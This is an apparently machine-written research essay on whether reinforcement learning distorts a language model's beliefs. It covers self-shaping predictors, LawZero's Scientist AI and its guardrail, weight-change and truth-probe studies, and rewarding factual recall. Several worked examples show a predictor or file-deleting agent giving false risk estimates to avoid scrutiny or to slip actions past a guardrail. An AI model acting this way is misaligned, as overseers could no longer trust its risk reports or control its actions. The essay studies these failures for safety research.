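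A critic was sceptical and asked whether any convergence result covers networks this expressive. The critic added that many different networks can implement the same best policy, and that developers do not train language models to convergence. The first side largely conceded the point for big models, expecting a large language model placed in a robot to keep most of its knowledge. It still expected a small, fast model distilled from the large one to lose much more. (The Othello network had learned to predict moves from expert games, not from reward, so it is only an analogy for reinforcement learning.)

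Whether reinforcement learning erases a model's knowledge of facts depends on the model's spare capacity and the length of training. A large model that has learned from a vast body of text is under little pressure to lose facts during a comparatively short period of reinforcement learning, although it may stop using them. Small specialised agents are under more pressure to lose them, but adding a loss for reconstructing the state of the world would favour keeping them even in these agents.

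### Predictors that shape their own data

Even when a predictor has its own weights and its own accuracy score, the policy can leave gaps in the data it learns from, as in the earlier example of an agent that deletes mostly in temporary folders. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how the predictor's own outputs can also change the data. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by understanding its users better, or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict.

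A risk predictor could improve its score in a similar way. Suppose an agent deletes a file whenever the predictor gives it less than a 50% chance of being in use, and only deletion reveals whether it was. Half the files have a 30% chance of being in use and half have a 1% chance. Honest forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.11. If the predictor instead gives 90% for every file in the uncertain half, the agent leaves those files alone, the false forecasts are never scored, and the average error falls to about 0.01. Steering the policy away from hard cases in this way threatens separate data, and through it the honesty of the forecasts.

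Whether a predictor learns such a strategy depends on the training algorithm. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a predictor that repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Guessing above 0.5 for the second number makes the first one perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but reduces the error later. Ordinary gradient descent does not take the later reduction into account, and predictors trained with it kept guessing close to zero. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner does not respond to it.

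A further experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to make less accurate predictions now in ways that made later predictions easier. The loss had not changed, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier guesses had made their current task easier. A developer who tries several predictors in live use and keeps the one with the smallest errors applies a mild form of the same selection.

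A second test used an agent that was supposed to maximize only its immediate reward. Cooperating lowered that reward and raised the reward at the next step, so the agent should never have cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method, used here without a population, produced agents that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent's current action usually matched its previous one, so cooperation coincided with the rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. As in the slot-machine example, the method treated rewards that merely accompanied an action as if the action had caused them.

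The simplest response is to train the predictor on fixed records that its outputs cannot affect, but this leaves it out of date. Consequence-invariant training is a more general approach, meant to stop a prediction's effects from influencing how the predictor learns. Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that the changes one learner makes mostly benefit another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in most versions of the two simple tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but had also changed users' interests faster and further.

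## The case for a predictor that is never trained on task reward

One response to these problems is to build a predictor that is never trained on task reward. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero are developing such a system, called Scientist AI. They also rule out letting any other consequence of the system's answers influence its training.

### From competing theories to a Predictor

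*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides Scientist AI into a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions. Neither part chooses actions. When several theories fit the data, the system averages their predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. For example, one theory might be that a file is left over from an old project, which gives it a 10% chance of being in use. Another might be that a yearly job depends on the file, which gives 90%. If the first theory is three times as probable as the second, the answer is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%.

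Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, described a similar pair, a generator and an estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator evaluates them independently. Some of the proposals can therefore be misleading without doing much harm, and only the estimator has to be neutral.

The formal version comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Here the central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes this towards

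Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n statements, and P₀ is a prior that favours simpler causal models of the world. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, the prior updated on the data. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the network approximates it. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements such as "a yearly job reads this file". The Predictor gives each a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ without regard to the effects of its answers, though an honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

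### Marking statements as statements

Most of the available data is text by people who may be mistaken or lying. Scientist AI therefore needs a preprocessing step called contextualization. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go into the dataset as facts, and everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The file is idle" becomes "an engineer wrote in the maintenance log on 3 May that the file is idle", which is true even if the engineer was wrong.

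The Predictor then has to explain why the engineer wrote this. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible causes. Suppose that 70% of such files are idle, and that engineers write "idle" for 90% of idle files but also for 60% of files in use, because they rarely check. The probability that this file is idle is then

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78

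The note reduces the chance that the file is in use from 30% to 22%. A hundred copies would not reduce it further if the best explanation for them is that people copied the first. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat, from which the system would mostly learn about the people making the claims.

In an interview Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the verified facts mainly serve to teach the network the difference between the two forms. A user can then use the factual form to ask about things like a person's intentions, for which the data contain only what people have said. This assumes that the factual form keeps its meaning on subjects so far from mathematics and program outputs. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing that assumption with paraphrases, translations, contradictions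 and pairs of questions that differ only in form. They specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

Marking could also reduce the influence of a goal in the prompt. The Predictor would receive an instruction to free up disk space as a record that a user had asked for this. That record should change the Predictor's estimate of whether a file is in use only if the request is evidence about the file.

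### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. Training may penalise a forecast for differing from Pₙ, but it may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers. They call this consequence-invariant training. The rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of the network, so developers may not pick a version because it had the best results after deployment.

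The ban extends to rewarding accuracy on future events. As Bengio explained in the interview, a system trained to be accurate in the future could benefit from lying now if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. (The earlier experiments on incentives to shift data found this kind of behaviour in very small learners.)

A consequence-invariant process would never make the update that favoured "2%" in the file example. If a deletion crashes a service, developers can add the crash as an ordinary observation to the dataset for a later training run, but the current Predictor does not learn from it.

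The Predictor still has to forecast the future, including the effects of actions. Bengio and colleagues propose an objective with two terms:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits explanations to past records, and the second trains forecasts to follow from those explanations. The stop-gradient operator, sg, prevents the second term from changing the explanations, so training cannot adjust them to produce a more convenient forecast.

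They also define invariance mathematically. If future outcomes are relabelled without changing the past or any prior probabilities, the training process must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor could steer the number to +5 by forecasting a move right whenever it is below 5 and left whenever it is above. If left and right are otherwise symmetrical, an invariant predictor cannot do this, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, since swapping left and right leaves that behaviour unchanged, so the definition excludes only some kinds of steering. The requirement applies to the training process, so a half-trained predictor may still violate the symmetry through ordinary errors.

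This arrangement gives the Predictor a separate training signal, but it separates the data only within a single run. If an agent uses the Predictor to decide what to delete, the agent's choices still determine which outcomes enter the next dataset. The theory models both what observations show and how they were selected, so an ideal posterior would account for this bias but remain uncertain about the files that nobody deleted.

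### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published prediction can affect the event it describes. Suppose customers withdraw their money from a bank if its published chance of failure is 50% or more. The bank fails 90% of the time if they withdraw and 10% of the time if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be correct once published, and the choice between them could decide whether the bank survives.

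In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect. But a system that checks the safety of actions has to know their real effects. The 2026 design instead treats publication as an intervention, as in the box game. The Predictor estimates the chance of the event if the system were to publish a figure q, and q is consistent if

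q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Setting q in this way may change beliefs about the future but not about the past. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, tries possible values of q. If several are consistent, it chooses by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. If none is consistent, it publishes a value that comes close. Someone still has to choose between outcomes, but people can inspect that choice in the code. This works only if the Predictor is accurate about forecasts that it would not normally make, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem.

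### What the safety argument proves

The scaffold also has a guardrail that, before releasing an answer, uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a recipe for a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure. The formal version measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the log-odds would rise by about 3.75, and the scaffold would compare this increase with a limit the designers set.

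Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind this guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm too far over the whole period of use. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, randomly initialised predictors are grouped into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C limits how many times larger training can make that share. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, this bound would be one in a million. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, which is argued for but not proved.

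Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the guardrail has to miss the danger every time. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous share would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors had a single flaw that made them underrate the danger of flattery, and the chatbot did its damage through flattery, the dangerous share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if training loss barely penalises the dangerous errors.

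The argument for a small C is that training uses no information about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Red-teamers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses. Failing to find any would not confirm the claim, especially because random initialisation almost never produces a network that predicts well.

The case also depends on the assumptions that the prior and data are neutral and that the ideal posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail. The theorem measures danger by that posterior, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, neither the Predictor nor the posterior it is compared with will reflect the hazard. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

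One objection is that a network could develop its own goals while learning to predict well. Bengio and colleagues reply that acting on such goals would require the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare. They add that the Explainer would make these errors harder to hide, because a false estimate of harm would have to agree with the probabilities of all the intermediate statements behind it. They concede that the network may also hold beliefs it never puts into words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) could not fully rule out another risk, that the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift. For example, "The file is in use" could come to mean something closer to "people would say the file is in use".

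### Building an agent from predictions

A predictor can guide actions without being trained on reward. For each possible action, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of achieving the user's goal and the probability of causing harm. Suppose the user wants to free up space, and deleting a file immediately has a 95% chance of doing so but a 30% chance of interrupting a program. Checking first, and deleting the file only if no program is using it, might have a 68% chance of freeing the space and a 1% chance of interrupting a program. If the scaffold rejects plans with more than a 5% chance of harm, it selects the second plan.

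This would close the loophole in the original file example, because completing deletions never trains the estimate that the rule depends on. The agent's stated and revealed beliefs would also match, since the scaffold acts on the Predictor's figures. This does not require separate weights. In the agent that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, one network would answer questions both about which action to take and about harm.

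However, searching for the best action brings back selection by outcome. Suppose that 1,000 possible actions each have a 30% chance of causing harm, and that the Predictor wrongly estimates the risk of 1% of them to be below the 5% limit. About ten dangerous actions will then pass the guardrail. If no safe action achieves the goal, the agent will choose one of these ten. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to get past the guardrail could find such errors more efficiently.

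Bengio's answer is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable its own probabilities are, and to reject an action if they are unreliable. Developers would also train the policy and the guardrail together, so that the policy does not optimise heavily where the guardrail is uncertain. This could help a good deal, but only if the uncertainty estimates are right for the actions that the search selects, and the search disproportionately selects actions that the Predictor has misjudged. Bengio said in the interview that similar mathematics gives guarantees for an agent. However, the 2026 safety argument does not cover agents, and it includes a warning that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

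Developers could also reintroduce selection. A company might keep replacing predictors that blocked too many profitable actions until it had one that rarely blocked them. This would violate the rules of consequence-invariant training, but nothing in the network enforces those rules, so the company has to follow them itself.

### Keeping the base model as the predictor

It takes much less work to save the base model before reinforcement learning, use it as the predictor, and let a trained copy choose the actions. Developers already have the base model, or can recover it by removing an adapter. It was never trained on task reward, and its training data do not come from the agent's actions. Fornasiere and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match human text has no goals as a predictive model, although a prompt can easily give it goals by getting it to imitate a person who has them.

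The flaw is that a base model predicts what people would write, which can differ from what is true. Suppose that 30 of 100 files are in use. Engineers write a note about each of the 70 idle files, but about only 10 of the files in use, because the other 20 are obviously in use. A model that perfectly predicts the notes will write "in use" 12.5% of the time (10 of 80 notes), although 30% of the files are in use. The model's answer also depends on who seems to be writing, so if the context describes an engineer hurrying to finish a clean-up, the model may answer that a file is idle because that is convenient for the engineer.

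How much this matters depends on the question. Wiblin pointed out that current models generally don't endorse a flat Earth, and Bengio agreed that they probably represent the truth internally. Bengio was more worried about errors that most people share, and about the lack of a reliable way to ask a model what it believes rather than what someone would say. For files with known outcomes, developers could compare the base model's probabilities with the facts and correct the probabilities. This would be harder for rare harms and for questions that nobody can check.

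Bengio also favours a compromise in which developers continue training an existing model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective. This would cost far less than starting again, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply because it requires training from scratch.

### Capability and the missing prototype

Wiblin worried that a system that never acts will learn less than one that can experiment. He recalled that earlier language models struggled to use a web page despite their broad knowledge. Bengio replied that the Predictor can learn from recordings of any agent's actions and their results. It can also estimate how much an experiment would reveal, although a person or an agent would have to carry it out. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models because reasoning about causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was sceptical, since AI companies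 would presumably invest more in the approach if that were so. Bengio thought the companies were too focused on short-term competition to consider it and had not yet seen the mathematics.

Cost is another obstacle. A monitor as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double computing costs, though Bengio thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. He estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars.

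Only trained systems can settle the question of capability, and LawZero had published no results from one by July 2026. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument, mentions only proposed experiments. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether the model deceives less and stays as capable. In early work, most of the open models that the team tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because they had been overfitted to the benchmarks. A lower score in the second kind of experiment would therefore not show that the Scientist AI objective caused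 the drop.

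## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

Most developers let task reward change the whole network. Researchers can still compare the weights from before and after reinforcement learning. If reward altered only how the model chooses and writes, its world model might remain intact even if developers hadn't deliberately separated it from the policy.

### How many weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had changed between 4.0% and 31.5% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers, changed 85–94%. Methods that learn from a fixed set of answers labelled as better or worse changed the fewest weights, 4–5%. GRPO changed 31.5% in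 one DeepSeek model and 14% in another.

Mukherjee and colleagues looked more closely at a training run with PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. During the run, 72% of the weights never received an update, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% ended with new values. When they repeated the training and updated only that 20%, the new model matched the first on 90.5% of its weights and scored slightly higher on a math test (72.2% against 69.8%).

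The 20% of weights that change lie in almost every matrix in every layer, so the network's predictions also depend on them. It would therefore be wrong to treat these weights as the policy and the rest as the world model. The change to each matrix is also nearly full rank, so a few directions cannot summarise it as they could summarise an adapter's change.

The exact percentages depend partly on how computers store numbers. Developers often use the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights in the model Qwen3-8B lie between 0.001 and 0.1, while most single updates lie between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Only 1.27% of the weights that received an update differed between one bfloat16 copy and the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient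 Distributed RL* (2026) explains that updates too small to change a bfloat16 weight are lost unless the developer also keeps a copy in the more precise float32 format, where they accumulate until they show up in bfloat16.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same models in float32 and got the same performance, with almost no weights left unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also criticises the original count, which treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance hides real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. A recount that allowed for the number format found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Numerical precision therefore explains why so many weights stay exactly the same, but reinforcement learning does seem to change weights less than supervised fine-tuning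 does.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of weights changed by reinforcement learning mainly to the training data, because a model needs little adjustment to learn from answers it would probably have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, whereas a preference method applied to unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

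Small changes to weights can still have large effects. Suppose a unit's output is the log-odds of "2%" over "30%", and the unit has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1. Moving every weight by 0.001 in the direction that favours "2%" raises the log-odds by about 4.1, which multiplies the odds by 60. A model that wrote "2%" 10% of the time would now write it 87% of the time.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

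Testing the model's abilities after training is a better way to tell whether its knowledge has survived. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of training settings, then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including one of general knowledge and one of common misconceptions. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks stayed almost level with GRPO but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in the math experiment.

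The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task. This divergence was averaged over the base model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty is averaged over the trained model's outputs. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a much smaller network, it accounted for 96%, compared with only 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved.

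The small network had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit was a correct label for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different sets of labels were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct set was closest to what the network already produced. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to preserve old abilities by staying close to the base model, which other methods can also do.

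Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point because it is on-policy, meaning it learns from answers the current model has just produced. It can reinforce a successful answer only if the model already writes it sometimes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 and 1, training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that always succeed.

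In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. For Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model raised accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered the average on other tasks, including safety tests, by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering that average. GRPO did cause some losses in other cases, such as a 3.4-point drop when the same model learned to follow instructions.

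Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning limits forgetting. Removing the KL penalty usually changed little, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's group comparison caused about as little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model produced new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. This suggests that on-policy data is the main reason for the reduced forgetting. But they found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation was 0.52, and some models forgot less than others that had moved less from the starting policy. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the starting policy produced.

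These results suggest that training on reward leaves most unrelated knowledge unchanged, which is consistent with the earlier formula, in which claims with equal reward keep their relative odds. The results are less reassuring about claims that reward depends on. Suppose a base model writes the false estimate "2%" and deletes a file 37% of the time, writes the honest "30%" and deletes it anyway 1% of the time, and otherwise leaves the file alone. Only deletion earns the full reward, whichever estimate the model writes. The policy closest to the base model that always earns full reward keeps the two kinds of deletion in the same proportion, so it gives the false estimate 97% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.97 from the base model. A policy that always wrote "30%" and deleted the file would have a divergence of 4.6. Staying close to a base model that rarely breaks rules openly therefore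 favours the false estimate over an open breach, and a benchmark of general knowledge would not detect either one.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Comparing internal activity can reveal changes that benchmarks miss. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, along with versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activity, at one layer and one token at a time, with its activity on the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". If this moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that location helped to store the fact.

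Training hardly changed where the network represents facts. Across seven sets of statements, maps of these locations in base Llama and its trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Copying activity from the base model into a trained one almost always worked, but copying it the other way often failed. Training apparently kept the old representations usable while adding new ones that did not work in the base model.

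Du and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity on false statements from its average activity on true ones to get a truth direction, which can serve as a linear probe. The probe from base Llama, applied to the Instruct model's activity, classified statements as true or false about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points on six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activity also switched its answers between "true" and "false" as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

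The direction associated with refusing requests did change. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%. The base model's refusal direction also transferred poorly in tests on Qwen and Gemma models. Training seems to have changed how these models respond to requests much more than how they represent simple facts.

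This is encouraging for separation, but the Instruct models had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of task reward. The statements were also simple and unambiguous, and the models gained nothing by getting them wrong.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows one model through 13 saved versions to isolate the effect of GRPO. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of input. Most of the change occurred in about ten features, and the largest shift grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting and the structure of reasoning, while those that weakened related more to the problem's content. Because the set of features stayed fixed, this method could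 miss new representations like those Du and colleagues found.

Other comparisons differ on how widespread the changes are. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) finds that trained models share most of their features with the base model, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning shifts internal structures further than reinforcement learning. But *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) finds that signals become stronger and more varied along many connections in three families of models. Reinforcement learning could keep the same features but change how strongly the network uses them.

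Reinforcement learning may also rotate the directions that represent a distinction inside the network. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO on math problems. Nabi looked in each model for the direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.45 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). A newly fitted probe still separated the two types of question perfectly. The result comes from one very small model and concerns the type of question, not truth. A classifier that used only the words in the questions did almost as well, so the probe may have been detecting vocabulary.

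*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides the closest evidence on truth itself. A probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff for reward. Rotation is therefore possible but not inevitable, and researchers need to test both the old probe and one fitted after training.

### Models that play a role

A model can change what it says without changing its internal representation of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They tested it on false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. To measure the model's internal representation of truth, they used a probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged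 0 and true ones 1.

Neither prompting the model to play a character nor supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers changed these scores much. Open Character Training, which also trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on the model's in-character descriptions of itself, changed them more. Sturgeon and colleagues compared these methods with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples, here bad medical advice, becomes harmful more broadly. They also challenged the models' false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

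| Training | Shift in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different statements. Its probe score comes from false claims about historical atrocities and the people responsible, and its other two figures come from a wider set of false claims. The comparison is therefore loose, but it shows that similar behaviour can accompany quite different internal changes. The two deeper kinds of training rotated the truth direction. Its cosine similarity with the original was 0.40 for Open Character Training and 0.58 for emergent misalignment, but stayed at 0.82 or higher after ordinary fine-tuning on a character.

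None of these methods used task reward, so the experiment cannot show whether training on task reward would shift the file agent's internal estimate along with its stated one. If it shifted only the stated estimate, the change would be easier to detect and perhaps to reverse.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement is, not whether the model believes it. Their results give some reason to suspect this. After fine-tuning on a character, the false claims that the character would have accepted scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They had already scored about 0.38 in the original model, perhaps because they sound plausible. However, a claim's score did help predict whether the fine-tuned model would defend it. The model defended claims with low scores about 7% of the time and those with high scores 27% of the time.

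### What a probe can establish

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that models learn from human writing, so a truth probe, like a base model's answers, probably reflects both fact and widely accepted belief.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that common probes measure the distance from a boundary between statements that researchers have labelled true and false. This distance is not a probability, so a score halfway along the scale does not mean that the model gives the statement a 50% chance of being true. To check a rule with a 5% limit, researchers would have to convert scores into probabilities using many files whose status they knew, and repeat the check after training.

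A probe's failure to find the truth in a network is weak evidence that the network no longer represents it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted under one rule got every answer backwards at some layers when the rule was reversed, but a new probe fitted under the reversed rule got every answer right at the same layers. The first probe had learned a shortcut that worked only under the original rule. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that truth signals transfer poorly between datasets, whereas Du and colleagues found that they transfer well for simple statements.

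The type of probe matters as well. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, before the models had finished writing their reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but probes that combined activity from many tokens worked well. On easier questions, they could often predict the answer long before another language model could infer it from the written reasoning. On harder questions this lead was much smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1 it almost vanished. An agent may therefore have settled on an answer before it writes out its deliberation about a file. But these probes predict only what the model will answer, so they would work just as well when that answer is false.

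Even a probe that reads the truth reliably does not show which estimate guides the agent's actions, a problem that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses. *Not One Belief* describes a study in which the direction that tracked a model's accuracy was almost at right angles to the one behind its stated confidence. Similarly, a file agent's activity could encode an honest estimate of 30% while its decision to delete depended on the "2%" it had just written. Du and colleagues altered activity along the truth direction, but they did not test whether this changed an agent's actions.

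## Experiments that reward correct factual answers

Comparisons of a model before and after training are easier to interpret when researchers choose the reward themselves. Several groups have rewarded models for correct factual answers, and their experiments show how far reward can change a model's stated beliefs when the rewarded answers are true.

### Rewarding recall

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three small open models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families to answer factual questions from memory. The models could not search and were told to give a short answer without reasoning first. A larger Qwen model judged the answers, giving a reward of 1 if an answer meant the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with five samples per question.

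Yang and colleagues wanted to measure recall of facts that the training questions had not covered. They had a language model compare each test question with the most similar training questions, and dropped the test question if any of them asked for the same fact. This left 3,300 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on these questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. The other two models made similar gains, and a Qwen model with 72 billion weights went from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers left Llama at 29.5% on the same test, and taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models barely helped.

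The exception was SimpleQA, a much harder set, where Llama went from 5.4% to 4.7% and the other two models changed by less than one point. The models so rarely answered these questions correctly that training had little to reinforce.

### Facts just out of reach

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model and counted the correct ones, a count they call the accessibility of the fact. They then looked at how the trained model did on the test questions that the original model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token. The trained model correctly answered about 52% of those for which 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and 6–13% of those for which none had been.

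They also counted how many questions a model could answer correctly at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the original models did in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up, so they could already produce most of the answers that training made reliable.

The improvement in first answers is stronger evidence than the result with 256 attempts that the models already held the information. If the answer is one of the 50 US states, a model that guesses at random will name the right one at least once in 256 attempts 99.4% of the time. But random guessing would not help a model put the right state first on questions it had never trained on.

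Part of that improvement may come from wording. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 answers from before training and only 5 from after. Its acceptance rate therefore rose by 14 points, compared with 8 for people. The sample is too small to correct the main result, but it suggests that the models also learned to phrase correct answers in a form the judge would accept.

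Yang and colleagues next trained separate models on equal numbers of easy, middling and hard questions. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, although they made up only about 18% of that set. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%. (These figures overlap, so they are not shares of the total.)

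The way GRPO samples and scores answers helps explain why the hardest questions were so useful. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.5%, there is about a 53% chance that it won't appear in 128 samples. Training draws five samples in each of eight passes through the data, so the answer has an 18% chance of appearing at least once, even if its probability never rises. If only one of the five samples is correct, its advantage is +2. If four are correct, each gets only +0.5, and if all five are correct, the model learns nothing from them. In the experiment, the average reward on the hardest questions started close to zero and rose steadily.

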